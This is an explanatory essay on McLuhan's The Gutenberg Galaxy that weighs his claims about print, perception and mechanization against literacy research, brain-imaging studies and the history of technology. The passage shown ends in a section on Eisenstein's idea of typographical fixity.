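# Marshall McLuhan's The Gutenberg Galaxy: print, mechanization and the comparison with AI

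## What is The Gutenberg Galaxy, and how does it argue?

*The Gutenberg Galaxy: The Making of Typographic Man* (1962) is Marshall McLuhan's book about how the alphabet and the printing press changed the way Europeans perceive and think. McLuhan (1911–1980) was a professor of English literature at the University of Toronto. He had trained at Cambridge as a scholar of the Elizabethan age, and he became famous in the 1960s as a theorist of media. He argues that the phonetic alphabet, and much later movable type, made sight more important than hearing in human experience, and that individualism, nationalism, specialized work and the factory owe a great deal to that change. "Typographic man" is his name for the visual, linear, individualist and specialist kind of person he thought print had produced. He believed electricity was already bringing the age of typographic man to an end.

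### A book made of quotations

The book has a prologue, 107 short, unnumbered sections and a longer closing chapter called "The Galaxy Reconfigured". Each section has a sentence for a title. McLuhan called these titles "chapter glosses" and listed them in an index at the back. *Marshall McLuhan and the Book* (Urban, 2004) gives a sample. In the first, on page 14, McLuhan presents Shakespeare's *King Lear* as a model of how people passed "from a world of roles to a world of jobs". In another, on page 155, he writes that change itself became the norm of social life with Gutenberg. Some glosses are much harder to connect with the sections they introduce.

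Sections average fewer than three pages, and many fill less than one. McLuhan usually quotes a passage from a scholar or a poet, comments on it for a few sentences or paragraphs, and moves on to another book. *Why Bother with Marshall McLuhan?*, a centenary essay in The New Atlantis, compares the result to a series of blog posts. It cites one section made up largely of three paragraphs from Iona and Peter Opie's study of schoolchildren's lore, with no comment after them. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, reviewing McLuhan in The New York Review of Books (1967), guessed that quotations made up half the book. McLuhan suggests in a prefatory note that readers may find the closing chapter "the best prologue".

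McLuhan called this form a mosaic: separate pieces laid side by side, with no single line running through them and no fixed viewpoint. In the prefatory note, which McLuhan's New Sciences' *The mosaic in A Faculty of Interrelations* reprints, he claimed that a mosaic of data and quotations is "the only practical means of revealing causal operations in history". The alternative, he wrote, would be a series of views of fixed relationships, as in a perspective drawing.

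McLuhan argues that a new medium changes many parts of life at the same time, and that these changes act on one another. A linear argument takes up one cause, then its effect, then the next cause, all from one point of view. On his theory, print taught this habit, so a historian who uses it to study print is relying on one of the effects he means to study. McLuhan instead places examples side by side so that the reader may notice a pattern they share. In the closing chapter, *The Galaxy Reconfigured*, he does this with William Blake's poetry, Adam Smith's economics and Karl Polanyi's history of the market (McLuhan, 1962). He wants the reader to see the same event in Blake's attack on reason cut off from imagination, Smith's description of thinking as a separate trade, and Polanyi's account of an economy separated from the rest of society.

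McLuhan drew the mosaic idea from several sources, including modern poetry and the newspaper. He writes on page 268 that the popular press has no single point of view and offers "a mosaic of the postures of the collective consciousness", a sentence Kuhns includes in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*. He took a definition of the grotesque from John Ruskin, as a set of symbols thrown together quickly, whose connection the beholder has to work out. He found a scientific precedent in the hearing researcher Georg von Békésy, whose *Experiments in Hearing* (1960) opens with a contrast between flat paintings and paintings in perspective. *Georg von Békésy* (McLuhan's New Sciences, 2018) records that McLuhan read this contrast as a case for "mosaic" methods in the study of hearing. In *Essential McLuhan*, he concluded, paradoxically, that the flat mosaic is the many-dimensional world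 and perspective is the abstraction, since it isolates sight from the other senses.

### Innis, Ong, Parry and Lord

McLuhan drew the idea that media drive history from Harold Innis, a political economist at Toronto who turned to the history of communication late in life. On page 216, McLuhan describes the book up to that point as "a gloss on a single text of Harold Innis". The text, from *The Bias of Communication* (1951), connects printing with the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the consolidation of vernacular languages and the rise of nationalism. McLuhan also credited Innis with first showing that the alphabet is an "aggressive and militant absorber and transformer" of cultures. In an essay that The New York Review of Books discussed in 1969, James Carey observed that Innis looked for the effects of media in social organization, while McLuhan looked for them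 in the senses and in thought.

That turn toward the senses owes much to Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar whom McLuhan had known in St. Louis. Ong's *Ramus, Method, and the Decay of Dialogue* (1958) is about Peter Ramus, a sixteenth-century French teacher of logic whose followers set out whole subjects as branching diagrams on the page. Ong saw this as part of a change in knowledge from something people talk through to something they look at. Quinton traces McLuhan's doctrine of the sense ratio to Ong's work.

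The prologue opens with a third debt, to Milman Parry and Albert Lord. Parry, a classicist who died in 1935, set out to prove that the Homeric poems were composed orally, and went to Yugoslavia to watch illiterate singers perform long epics. His student Lord published the results in *The Singer of Tales* (1960). They found that oral poetry has its own patterns, which depend on learning and practising the art without writing. McLuhan proposed to extend their contrast between oral and written poetry to "the forms of thought and the organization of experience in society and politics". This is a big extension, because nobody can observe medieval readers the way Parry and Lord observed singers. McLuhan's New Sciences' *Parry and Lord in McLuhan* (2016) argues that the debt runs through the classicist Eric Havelock, because McLuhan had been working on his book since 1952 and Lord's came out only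 a year or so before he finished.

### The terms and the four periods

The argument rests on three terms. An *extension* is a technology seen as a human sense or faculty moved outside the body, or "outered", as McLuhan puts it. On page 5 he counts the wheel, the alphabet and radio as extensions. He says there that our private senses constantly translate into one another, and that we call this exchange consciousness. The drawback of extensions is that they are "closed systems", which do not translate into one another.

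The *sense ratio* is the balance among sight, hearing, touch and the other senses in a person's experience. McLuhan holds that when people externalize one sense in a technology, the whole ratio changes, and they come to resemble what they have made. This happens as they "interiorize" the technology, or as using it becomes second nature. He offers no unit for the ratio and no way to measure it. Quinton complained that the word "ratio" implies a mathematical precision that McLuhan nowhere approaches. He also raised the case of people blind from birth, who read by touch or listen to a reader and are often as individual, specialized and detached as any typographic man.

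The *phonetic alphabet* is writing whose letters stand for sounds and have no meaning of their own, which McLuhan called "the meaningless sign linked to the meaningless sound". He contrasted it with Egyptian, Babylonian, Mayan and Chinese writing, which he said represented reality in pictures and so needed a great many signs. The distinction is less sharp than he claimed, since Egyptian and Mayan scribes also used many signs for sound alone.

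With these terms McLuhan divides history into four periods. In the oral period people live by speech and hearing. In the manuscript period, which begins with the alphabet, people copy books by hand and, he says, still largely hear them. The print period begins with Gutenberg in the mid-fifteenth century, and the electric period with the telegraph in the nineteenth. The periods overlap, and McLuhan was most interested in the overlaps. He wrote in the prologue that his contemporaries were as far into the electric age as the Elizabethans had been into the age of print, which is about right if the two ages began with the first telegraph lines and the first printed Bibles.

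Quinton pointed out that the scheme doesn't establish what makes a medium dominant in its period, and McLuhan never cleared this up. If a medium is dominant only when nearly everyone uses it, the print period starts with mass literacy, about a century before Quinton was writing. If it is enough for the ruling class to get its important information that way, the print period can start around 1500, but the electric age had not arrived by the 1960s, because rulers still read.

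The whole argument, which McLuhan scatters over nearly three hundred pages, comes to six steps:

1. A technology extends a human sense or faculty. As people interiorize it, their sense ratio changes, and "a new translation of culture occurs" (page 40).
2. The phonetic alphabet extends sight. It takes people "from the magical world of the ear to the neutral visual world" (page 18).
3. Manuscript culture leaves the change half finished. Only with "exactly uniform and repeatable type" does sight break away from the other senses (page 54).
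4. People who grow up with print become typographic man.
5. They apply the printer's method to everything else, breaking a process into uniform parts and arranging the parts in sequence. McLuhan calls this homogeneous segmentation, and he makes printing the pattern for all later mechanization.
6. Electric technology works simultaneously instead of in sequence, and so it undoes the habits of print and returns people to something like the interdependence of an oral society.

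Some of these steps could be true even if others are false. Printing could have been a model for the factory (step 5) even if it left everyone's senses unchanged, and someone could accept the first four steps and still doubt that electricity reverses them. The details are also less reliable than the outline. On page 253 McLuhan writes that the discovery of curved space in 1905 dissolved the Gutenberg galaxy in theory, two generations after the telegraph had invaded it in practice. But Einstein introduced curved space ten years later, with general relativity, and his 1905 theory doesn't include it.

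### The prize and the quarrel over method

The book won the 1962 Governor General's Award for non-fiction, then Canada's highest literary honour. Northrop Frye, the country's best-known literary critic, chaired the selection committee. He and McLuhan were colleagues at Toronto, and their relations were tense. In a 1963 essay on Romantic poetry, excerpted in McMaster University's *Northrop Frye on Marshall McLuhan* (2011), Frye cited the book for the connection between the visual sense and self-hypnosis. The same year, the English critic Frank Kermode remarked that in "a truly literate society" the book would start a long debate (quoted in Edwards, *The Soft Machine*, 1968).

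The debate came mostly after *Understanding Media* (1964) had made McLuhan a celebrity, and much of it concerned his method. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein (1968) made the most damaging complaint in a footnote to *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, where she wrote that McLuhan had "deliberately jumbled his data" and was "unconcerned about historical context". In the same footnote, she credited his book with showing her how little historians had written on the consequences of printing, and conceded that nobody had yet supplied an adequate context. Her own article shows what she found missing in his book, because she starts from figures that readers can check and draws conclusions they can dispute. A hard-working copyist finished two books in a little under a year, while an early printed edition ran from two hundred to a thousand copies.

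Ong, whose work did much to prompt the book, first reviewed it very favourably. He later called it "a racy survey, indifferent to some scholarly detail", but still "uniquely valuable" for suggesting how deep the changes from illiteracy to print went.

Quinton criticized the mosaic itself in the issue of 23 November 1967. He pointed out that McLuhan's books are full of "thus" and "therefore", and that the odd layout hides an ordinary theory with first principles and consequences. On his reading, McLuhan makes a loose linear argument and uses the talk of mosaics to excuse the looseness. His example is McLuhan's claim that print created the large national army. Print may have been necessary for such armies, but they appeared with the French Revolution at the earliest, some three centuries into the age of print, and railways did more for them than training manuals. Quinton also objected that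 McLuhan could explain away any criticism by dismissing the critic as a victim of print.

The magazine's reviewer of 2 January 1969 was kinder to this book than to its successors. He or she thought it "well justified as a first stage" of inquiry, even if not much in it would have survived testing. Tom Wolfe had suggested that people would soon tell McLuhan to start proving it. The reviewer thought they should first tell him "Start saying it", in terms definite enough to be right or wrong. The New Atlantis essay is harsher, arguing that McLuhan "never made arguments, only assertions", though it praises his eye for scholarship that later became classic.

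In December 1963 McLuhan wrote to the psychiatrist J. C. Carothers, whose work he had used in the book, that its mosaic form had baffled some readers. He defended it as a way of relating matters that "cannot be presented in ordinary lineal exposition". This defence has some merit. A reader who meets Blake, Smith and Polanyi within a few pages may well see a likeness that three separate monographs would hide, and Eisenstein's footnote is evidence that the book could prompt a careful historian to do further research. But noticing a likeness doesn't show a cause, and McLuhan promised causes in the prefatory note. To find out whether print produced the national army, one has to know which came first, by how long, and what else was happening, and a quotation taken out of its setting loses that information. McLuhan also seems wrong to claim that only a mosaic will do, since the main argument fits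 into six numbered sentences.

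## Did print change how people perceive and think?

McLuhan's account of what print did to people begins with speech. He says that spoken words reach a listener from all around, and that people who live by speech are closely involved in one another's lives. In a passage beginning on page 22, which rocketderp's *Marshall McLuhan Schizophrenia Literacy* (2025) reproduces, he writes that the phonetic alphabet separated thought from action and made every literate person since the Greeks "a split man, a schizophrenic". He seems to mean divided rather than ill. He thought no other kind of script could do this, and that the alphabet was the only way people could leave tribal life.

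According to McLuhan, medieval readers read slowly and usually aloud, so they were still listening. Uniform type then caused what he calls the "fission of the senses" (page 54). Readers could now move quickly and silently along lines of identical letters, in copies they assumed matched everyone else's. McLuhan thought years of this trained people in the habits of the person he calls typographic man. Readers sit still in front of the page, like someone looking at a painting in perspective, and get used to seeing the world from one fixed point. They take in one thing after another and start to expect causes and reasons to come in sequence too. Having learned to use one sense apart from the others, they also find it natural to separate one job, or one branch of knowledge, from the rest.

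McLuhan also credits print with encouraging both individualism and nationalism. "Print is the technology of individualism," he writes on page 158, since a cheap, portable book lets people study alone and form private opinions. Print also fixes a spoken language in one standard form, and he thought people who saw their own language made uniform on the page could begin to see themselves as a nation. On page 235, he says print produces national uniformity and centralized government, but also individualism and opposition to government. One cause can have opposite effects, but McLuhan doesn't explain when to expect each one, so it is hard to think of a country whose history would count against his claim.

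McLuhan also combines three claims that need different evidence. In *Is the Book Dead?* (1968), he credits the new visual environment to "alphabetic writing and the book, especially with print", as if these were one event. The first claim is that literacy of any kind changes the mind, which could be tested by comparing readers with non-readers. The second is that the alphabet changes it in a way that other scripts don't, which would require comparing readers of alphabets with readers of other scripts. The third, which matters most to a book about Gutenberg, is that print changes it beyond anything handwriting had already done, and testing that would mean comparing readers of print with readers of manuscripts. Nearly all the evidence, McLuhan's and everyone else's, compares readers with non-readers.

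### Carothers and the "African mind"

McLuhan's main psychological source was "Culture, Psychiatry, and the Written Word", an article that J. C. Carothers published in the journal *Psychiatry* in November 1959. In a 1963 letter to Carothers, which the online archive Aphelis reprints, McLuhan says that reading the article "decided me to settle down and write the Gutenberg Galaxy". His discussion of the 14-page article is longer than the article.

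Carothers argued that rural Africans who could not read lived largely in a world of sound, in which words had power over the hearer. He thought literacy moved people into a visual world that they could view with detachment, and let them separate their thoughts from their actions. McLuhan made the claim stronger. In a text reprinted in McLuhan's New Sciences, he reports Carothers as saying that the preliterate African "scarcely regards sight as a sense organ at all". This seems implausible, because people who herd cattle and hunt rely on sight. McLuhan also writes on page 33 of the *Galaxy* that literacy affects the African's physiology as well as his "psychic life".

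Carothers ran the Mathari Mental Hospital in Nairobi from 1938 to 1950, and had no background in psychiatry when he took the job. In 1951, according to the medical history journal Hektoen International, he published a paper likening the normal African brain to that of a European whose frontal lobes had been partly disconnected by surgery. *The network approach*, a 2023 paper by mental health researchers working in Kenya, faults him for concluding that all Africans share a single culture. McCulloch (1995), in a history of colonial psychiatry, traces the idea of an "African mind" to the colonial belief in African inferiority. By 1959 Carothers was putting more weight on culture than on heredity, a view McLuhan repeats on page 35. But Carothers was still generalizing about all Africans, and McLuhan used his work to draw conclusions about people everywhere.

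The comparison would be poor evidence even if an unprejudiced observer had made it. Rural Africans and western Europeans differed in schooling, wealth, religion and law, and one group lived under the other's rule, so the comparison can't separate the effect of literacy from the effects of these other differences. It also compares people with no writing to people with both an alphabet and printed books, so it can't isolate the effect of the alphabet or the press.

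### Records, schools and the Vai

A better argument that writing changes thought appeared a year after McLuhan's book, in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963) by the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt. They drew on some of the same sources as McLuhan, including Innis, Havelock and *Explorations*, a Toronto journal he had helped to edit. They rejected the idea of a "primitive mind", but thought their colleagues had gone too far in denying any important difference between literate and non-literate societies. The difference they describe concerns memory.

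Goody and Watt's best example comes from the Tiv of Nigeria, who cited long genealogies in court to settle what one man owed another. British administrators wrote the genealogies down. Forty years later their successors were still using the lists, but the Tiv said the lists were wrong. Goody and Watt argued that a Tiv genealogy describes how living groups are related, and that people adjust it without noticing as families grow, split and move. Similarly, the Gonja of northern Ghana said around 1900 that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later the Gonja said he had five sons. A society with written records can't forget the earlier versions so easily, and Goody and Watt thought this forced literate people to see that the past had been different from the present.

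The Tiv and Gonja cases show that writing can change what a society knows about itself without changing how its members perceive. Goody and Watt thought the alphabet mattered, and defined it strictly as a system with separate signs for consonants and vowels, but these cases don't depend on it. The officials' lists would have caused the same quarrel if they had been written in Chinese characters.

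Psychologists of the time made claims closer to McLuhan's. In Senegal in the 1960s, Patricia Greenfield found that Wolof children who went to school sorted pictures more flexibly than those who didn't, and explained their choices more fully. She attributed this partly to written language, which has to make sense without a speaker present. But the children who could read had also spent years in a classroom. In *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), Scribner and Cole pointed out that no study of this kind had tested the effects of literacy separately from those of schooling.

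Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole were able to study literacy apart from schooling among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, with characters that stand for syllables. Between 20 and 25 percent of Vai men could use it, and they had learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers. They wrote letters, kept business accounts and recorded who gave what at funerals. The fieldwork ran from 1973 to 1978, according to Spinuzzi's *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (2018), and Scribner and Cole published the full results in *The Psychology of Literacy* in 1981.

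The researchers first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those in the earlier studies. People with more schooling did better, but people who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read at all. The researchers then tested whether literacy makes people more aware of language itself, for example by asking them to define words or say what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai readers did slightly better on some of these tests, but a person's score on one test hardly predicted their score on another, so there was no sign of a general underlying ability.

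After a year of this, Scribner and Cole changed their approach and based their tests on how the Vai used their script. Since people mostly used it for letters, the researchers taught volunteers a simple board game and asked them to explain it, once to a listener who had never played and once in a dictated letter. Men who knew the script gave far more information both times. They also tended to begin by saying what sort of thing they were going to describe, as a proper Vai letter does. Another test used recordings of slow, broken-up speech. Readers had no advantage when the breaks came between words, but advanced readers understood more than anyone else when the breaks came between syllables.

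Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy had real effects, but only on skills close to those people practised. They found that learning the script brought no general gain in abstraction or reasoning, and on every task some people who couldn't read scored high. These findings count against the broad claim that literacy makes a new kind of mind. The web text *Oral Vs. Literate Cultures* calls the study perhaps the most compelling rejoinder to Ong, and it applies to McLuhan for the same reason.

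### What reading does to the brain

McLuhan's claim about the senses is different from the claim about abstract thought, and brain imaging can test it more directly. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults without having gone to school as children, and 31 had gone to school in childhood. The second group let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, much as the Vai had. The scanner tracked blood flow, a sign of brain activity, while people looked at letters, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech.

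Learning to read did change vision. The better people read, the more strongly a patch of the left visual cortex responded to strings of letters. In better readers, other visual areas responded more to almost every kind of picture. Even the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eye sees, responded more to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, which fits their practice at reading along horizontal lines. But the patch that responded to letters responded somewhat less to faces in people who had learned to read as children. Most of the other effects also appeared in people who had learned as adults.

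These findings suit McLuhan quite well, but an area that handles the sounds of speech also responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people. When readers had to decide whether something they heard was a real word, the letter patch also became active, which did not happen in illiterate people. Written sentences activated almost the whole left-hemisphere network for spoken language in readers. If "fission of the senses" means that sight works more independently of hearing, Dehaene and colleagues found something close to the opposite, since reading linked the two. The study is small, with only ten illiterate people, and more activity in a brain area is not the same as a change in McLuhan's unmeasured sense ratio.

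Newer studies follow the same people over time, which gives better evidence that reading causes the change. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school, and saw a response to words emerge as they learned to read. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, gave illiterate adults in northern India six months of reading lessons. Activity in their visual cortex became more closely coordinated with activity in deeper parts of the brain that help direct the eyes and attention. *Changed functional connectivity at rest in functional illiterates after extensive literacy training* reports changes in the visual network of 20 German adults who had spent years at school without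 learning to read properly. These adults had been surrounded by print all their lives, so the changes seem to have come from the training rather than from exposure to print.

### The alphabet and the press

The evidence for a special effect of the alphabet is thin. Dehaene and colleagues note that reading uses the same site in the visual cortex whatever the culture or script. The Indian adults learned Devanagari, in which each basic sign stands for a consonant with its vowel, and their visual systems changed too. An alphabet may have more effect on hearing. In 2022 Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues looked for the stronger response to speech in 91 Hindi speakers, only some of whom could read Devanagari. They didn't find it, though readers did have closer links between areas for speech sounds and for handwriting. The difference might come from the script or from something else about the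 two studies. If the script is the cause, the alphabet strengthens the brain's response to speech, and McLuhan was wrong to think its special effect was on vision.

The Vai script is also awkward for McLuhan. Its characters stand for sounds and have no meaning of their own, so it fits his phrase about meaningless signs and meaningless sounds. Yet it had been in use for a century and a half without producing typographic man. He could reply that only a full alphabet, as Goody and Watt define it, counts, but then he would have to explain what separate signs for consonants and vowels add.

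These studies compare people who can read with people who can't, so they don't isolate the effect of print. A merchant in 1400 who read and wrote letters and ledgers by hand would presumably have had the same patch of visual cortex as a modern reader. A separate effect of print would have to be a further change in people who could already read. To find it, a researcher would hold literacy constant and vary the page. For example, an experimenter could teach two groups from the same texts, giving one group handwritten copies that differ and the other identical printed copies, and later test both for the habits McLuhan describes. A historian could compare regions with similar schools and similar numbers of readers, where some got presses much earlier than others. Both studies would have to control for how much people read. Print also had an important effect through literacy, because cheaper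 books led more people to read, but that effect doesn't require a new kind of perception.

The Vai are close to being readers without print. They write their script by hand, with no spaces between words and no standard spelling, and read by saying strings of syllables aloud until the words become clear. McLuhan describes medieval reading similarly. A defender of McLuhan could therefore say he would have predicted the Vai results, since he thought handwriting only partly changed how people perceive and think. The study can't settle this, because the Vai most used to printed books were those who had been to school, and schooling, rather than print, may explain their better scores.

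McLuhan is more convincing when his argument doesn't depend on the senses. On page 149 he writes that scribal culture could have "neither authors nor publics such as were created by typography". A printed edition lets a writer reach strangers in many towns at about the same time, and copyists worked too slowly for that. National feeling could also grow from laws, schoolbooks and newspapers in one standard language, whether or not print had separated sight from hearing. James Carey came to a similar view of McLuhan's work in general. According to The New York Review of Books, he concluded that social institutions cause the effects McLuhan attributes to the sensory qualities of media.

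### A change over centuries

A defender's best reply to all these tests is that McLuhan was writing about a civilization over several centuries, and nobody should expect to see such changes in a few hundred villagers or a brain scanner. The book supports this reply in the passage that begins on page 22, where he writes that the first shock of a new technology wears off as the whole community absorbs the new habit, and that "the real revolution" is the long adjustment of social life that follows. Scribner and Cole also offer some support. They call the move from cultural history to the development of individual people "a big jump", and they expected broader skills to appear where a society puts writing to many more uses than the Vai did.

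I think the reply does protect McLuhan from the charge that the Vai refute him.

It gives less support to McLuhan's account of the senses. In the same passage, he says that a new technology sets up new sense ratios "at once" and that the people who first encounter it respond most strongly. Adults who have just learned to read are such people, and their sight and speech seem to become more closely connected.

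Moving the effect to a whole culture also makes it harder to show that print was the cause. Between 1450 and 1800 Europe gained more schools, Protestant churches, overseas trade and stronger states, and any of these could have made people more individualist or more attached to a nation. A defender of McLuhan would need cases in which print spread and the others didn't, or the reverse, and would have to explain how the change passes from one generation to the next. Goody and Watt explain this by the fact that written records outlast the people who make them, and Innis by the institutions that control communication. With either explanation, a defender can keep much of what McLuhan says about authors, publics and nations, but no longer needs the fission of the senses to explain it.

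## Was movable type the model for all later mechanization?

McLuhan's claim that other trades copied the printer's method has to be judged as history of technology. On page 124, in a sentence Kuhns includes, McLuhan writes that typography provided "the first uniformly repeatable 'commodity', the first assembly line, and the first mass-production". Kuhns records that McLuhan had already called the mechanization of writing "the original assembly line" in a 1960 anthology. Whether typography fits this description depends on what printers did.

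### How a hand printer worked

In the traditional account, a punch cutter carves a letter, raised and in mirror image, on the end of a steel rod. The cutter hammers this punch into a small block of copper to make a matrix, which holds the sunken shape of the letter. A caster fits the matrix into a hand mould and pours in molten metal. The mould adjusts to the width of an *i* or an *m* but keeps every piece the same height. Each pour makes one piece of type, and one matrix can produce thousands of pieces.

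The alloy of lead, tin and antimony was difficult to get right because it had to keep its shape as it cooled. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, notes that the earliest known published instructions for making type date from 1540, nearly a century after Gutenberg. Gutenberg was secretive. According to the IEEE Computer Society, a 1439 lawsuit in Strasbourg revealed that he had asked a partner to take apart an object in four pieces so that nobody could tell what it was. The nineteenth-century printer Theodore Low De Vinne guessed that it was a type mould.

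Once there is enough type, a compositor picks letters one at a time from a compartmented tray called a case and lines them up in a hand-held stick. He adds blank spacers to even out each line and locks the finished lines into a frame. One pressman dabs the type with oily ink. Another lays damp paper over the type, slides both under the press and pulls a bar that forces a flat plate down. They repeat this for every copy. Afterwards they wash the type, and the compositor returns each letter to its compartment, ready for a different page.

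McLuhan's description fits printing in several ways. The cast letters are the uniform parts, the cutter, caster, compositor and pressmen divide the labour, and the press gives repeatable output. In *Understanding Media* (page 116), he calls the breaking up of a process into a sequence of "movable, yet uniform, parts" the "formal essence of the printing press". The passage also appears in Kuhns.

The comparison with an assembly line is looser. Henry Ford's workers assembled every car, but a compositor assembles a page only once and then moves on to a different one. The press makes the identical copies without assembling anything, so printing is closer to stamping out metal parts than to building cars.

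### From the print shop to the market

The closing chapter extends the argument from printing to industry and economics. McLuhan starts with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's claim in *Science and the Modern World* (1925) that the nineteenth century's greatest invention was "the invention of the method of invention". McLuhan says that Whitehead doesn't elaborate, and he explains the method himself as starting with the result one wants and working backwards to the first step. A manufacturer planning a new product must do this, as must the author of a detective story, who knows the murderer before writing the first page. On McLuhan's account, Edgar Allan Poe worked out the same method for poetry by first deciding what effect a poem should have on the reader.

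McLuhan thought this method was already implicit in the printer's homogeneous segmentation. A printer has to know what the finished page will look like before choosing the letters, but tailors cutting cloth and masons cutting stone for arches already worked from the finished product before Gutenberg. Whitehead did elaborate on the method, describing it as a disciplined attack on one difficulty after another between a scientific idea and a usable product. He gave much of the credit to the training of professional scientists in Germany, an explanation based on institutions that has little to do with type.

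McLuhan draws on Adam Smith and Karl Polanyi to connect the method to the market. He writes that Newton's laws of mechanics were "latent in Gutenberg typography" and that Smith applied them to production and consumption. Polanyi, an economic historian, had argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that a self-regulating market in land, labour and money became separate from the rest of society only in the nineteenth century. McLuhan compares this split to the separation of one sense from the others. He says a market society takes centuries of Gutenberg technology to create, and that it was therefore absurd to try setting up market economies in countries like Russia or Hungary, where feudal conditions had lasted into the twentieth century.

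Neither Smith nor Polanyi gives print this role. Smith's famous example of divided labour is a pin factory. Polanyi attributed the self-regulating market to the arrival of expensive machinery in a commercial society, and to governments that deliberately created markets in labour and land. Hungary is an odd example for McLuhan to choose, because Buda had a press before 1500 and the country moved to a market economy within a few years of 1989. He could argue that print had had enough time to take effect by then, but he doesn't say how long that takes.

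McLuhan's interest in mechanization owed a good deal to Sigfried Giedion, a Swiss historian of architecture. His *Mechanization Takes Command* (1948) describes how everyday things such as bread, locks, chairs and baths were mechanized. McLuhan and his Toronto colleagues read Giedion closely. *McLuhan & Williams on discovering 'auditory space'* (McLuhan's New Sciences, 2016) places McLuhan's "first discovery of acoustic space" in a seminar discussion of Giedion's work, apparently in 1954.

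But Giedion traced the assembly line to Oliver Evans's flour mill of the 1780s, where belts and screws carried the grain from one machine to the next, and to the slaughterhouses of Cincinnati, where carcasses hanging from a rail passed a row of men who each did one job. The important feature for Giedion was that the work moved without anyone carrying it, as someone had to do in a print shop.

### Did print come first?

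McLuhan's statements about print and industry support three different claims. In the sentence on page 124, he claims that print did these things first. In *Understanding Media*, he calls printing "the archetype of all subsequent mechanization", which may mean only that later industry has the same structure. In his 1969 *Playboy* interview, he makes a causal claim, that type was "directly responsible" for the assembly line and "its offspring, the Industrial Revolution" (quoted by Kuhns). It is strange to put the assembly line before the Industrial Revolution, since Ford's came well over a century after the first cotton mills, unless McLuhan means that the print shop was itself the assembly line.

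McLuhan's claim that print came first is the easiest to check, and it is false as he states it. People in Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, were mass-producing a repeatable commodity, coins, in the seventh century BCE, some two thousand years before Gutenberg. A worker put a blank piece of metal on an engraved die and struck it, and one die could make thousands of near-identical coins.

Venice also had something like an assembly line before there was a printed Bible. The Castilian traveller Pero Tafur, who visited the city's naval dockyard in the 1430s, described a boat towing a galley along a channel while workers handed out ropes, weapons and food from windows on either side. The galley was ready for sea by the time it reached the end of the channel.

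Even movable type wasn't new. Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024) dates movable characters in China to around the year 1000, and printers there used carved wooden blocks even earlier. A defender could make the narrower claim that Gutenberg was the first European to make a complex product in quantity from reusable metal parts. That may well be right, but McLuhan claimed much more.

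### The clock and the letter *i*

The clock is another possible model for later mechanization. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the American critic Lewis Mumford argued that the clock, rather than the steam engine, was the key machine of the industrial age. Monks needed to pray at fixed hours, and mechanical clocks, which appeared in Europe more than a century before Gutenberg's press, met that need. Mumford thought clocks led people to treat time as a supply of equal units, so that an employer could buy it by the hour and many people could work to one schedule. He also considered printing important, and saw type as an early example of standardized, interchangeable parts. McLuhan's comparison was therefore not new, though he gave it much more weight.

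McLuhan replied in *Understanding Media* that Mumford had overlooked the phonetic alphabet, which had first made it possible to divide time into uniform pieces. But Su Song built a large water-driven clock in China in the late eleventh century without a phonetic alphabet. Like later machinery, the clock also runs by itself, whereas a press needed someone to pull the bar. The press seems to be the better model for a factory's products, and the clock for its machines and working day.

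The comparison also assumes that the parts were uniform, and Gutenberg's may not have been. In 2000 Paul Needham, a librarian at Princeton, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a physics graduate, reported a computer analysis of Gutenberg's first typeface. If he had cast every lowercase *i* from one matrix, all the printed *i*'s should have had nearly the same shape, apart from damage and differences in inking. When they grouped images of the letter by shape, they found hundreds of groups. *Analysis of the Gutenberg 42-line Bible types aided by type-image recognition*, by Agata and Agata, reports that Agüera y Arcas concluded that Gutenberg had either used many matrices side by side or kept making new, temporary ones. If the matrices were temporary, according to History of Information, casting the type destroyed the mould, and he had to form the letter again for the next casting.

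Later studies turned to the 42-line Bible of about 1455. Alabert and Rangel (2010) measured letters on a single page and also found several matrices for one letter, but their sample was only ten *i*'s and 21 *a*'s. Agata and Agata used 46 pages with about 120,000 letters. They looked at the short strokes that printers put over a letter to mark an omitted *n* or *m*. The gap between stroke and letter varied less on pages from the start of the print run than on later pages, which may mean that the printers added matrices as they went along. Strokes and letters also seem to have had separate punches.

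Agüera y Arcas, in *Computational History In Action*, places Gutenberg's work halfway between handwriting and typography, and thinks a series of European printers developed typography proper over several decades. *On the origin of patterning in movable Latin type*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden, tests an opposing hypothesis, that Gutenberg and his associates had a standardized system for making type, which Italian printers then adapted for roman letters. Both could be partly right, since letters can vary slightly in outline and still follow a common system of proportions. But "exactly uniform and repeatable type", a phrase on which McLuhan relies heavily, is probably wrong for the 1450s.

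### Did print fix texts?

Printed copies can be uniform even when the type isn't, because a page with a hundred slightly different *i*'s will print the same hundred, in the same places, on every sheet. Elizabeth Eisenstein, who had complained that McLuhan jumbled his data, gave this uniformity a large role in her own *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes added errors each time they copied a text, but printers could give scholars in many towns the same text and correct it in the next edition. "Typographical fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning," she wrote, in a passage quoted on A Working Library.

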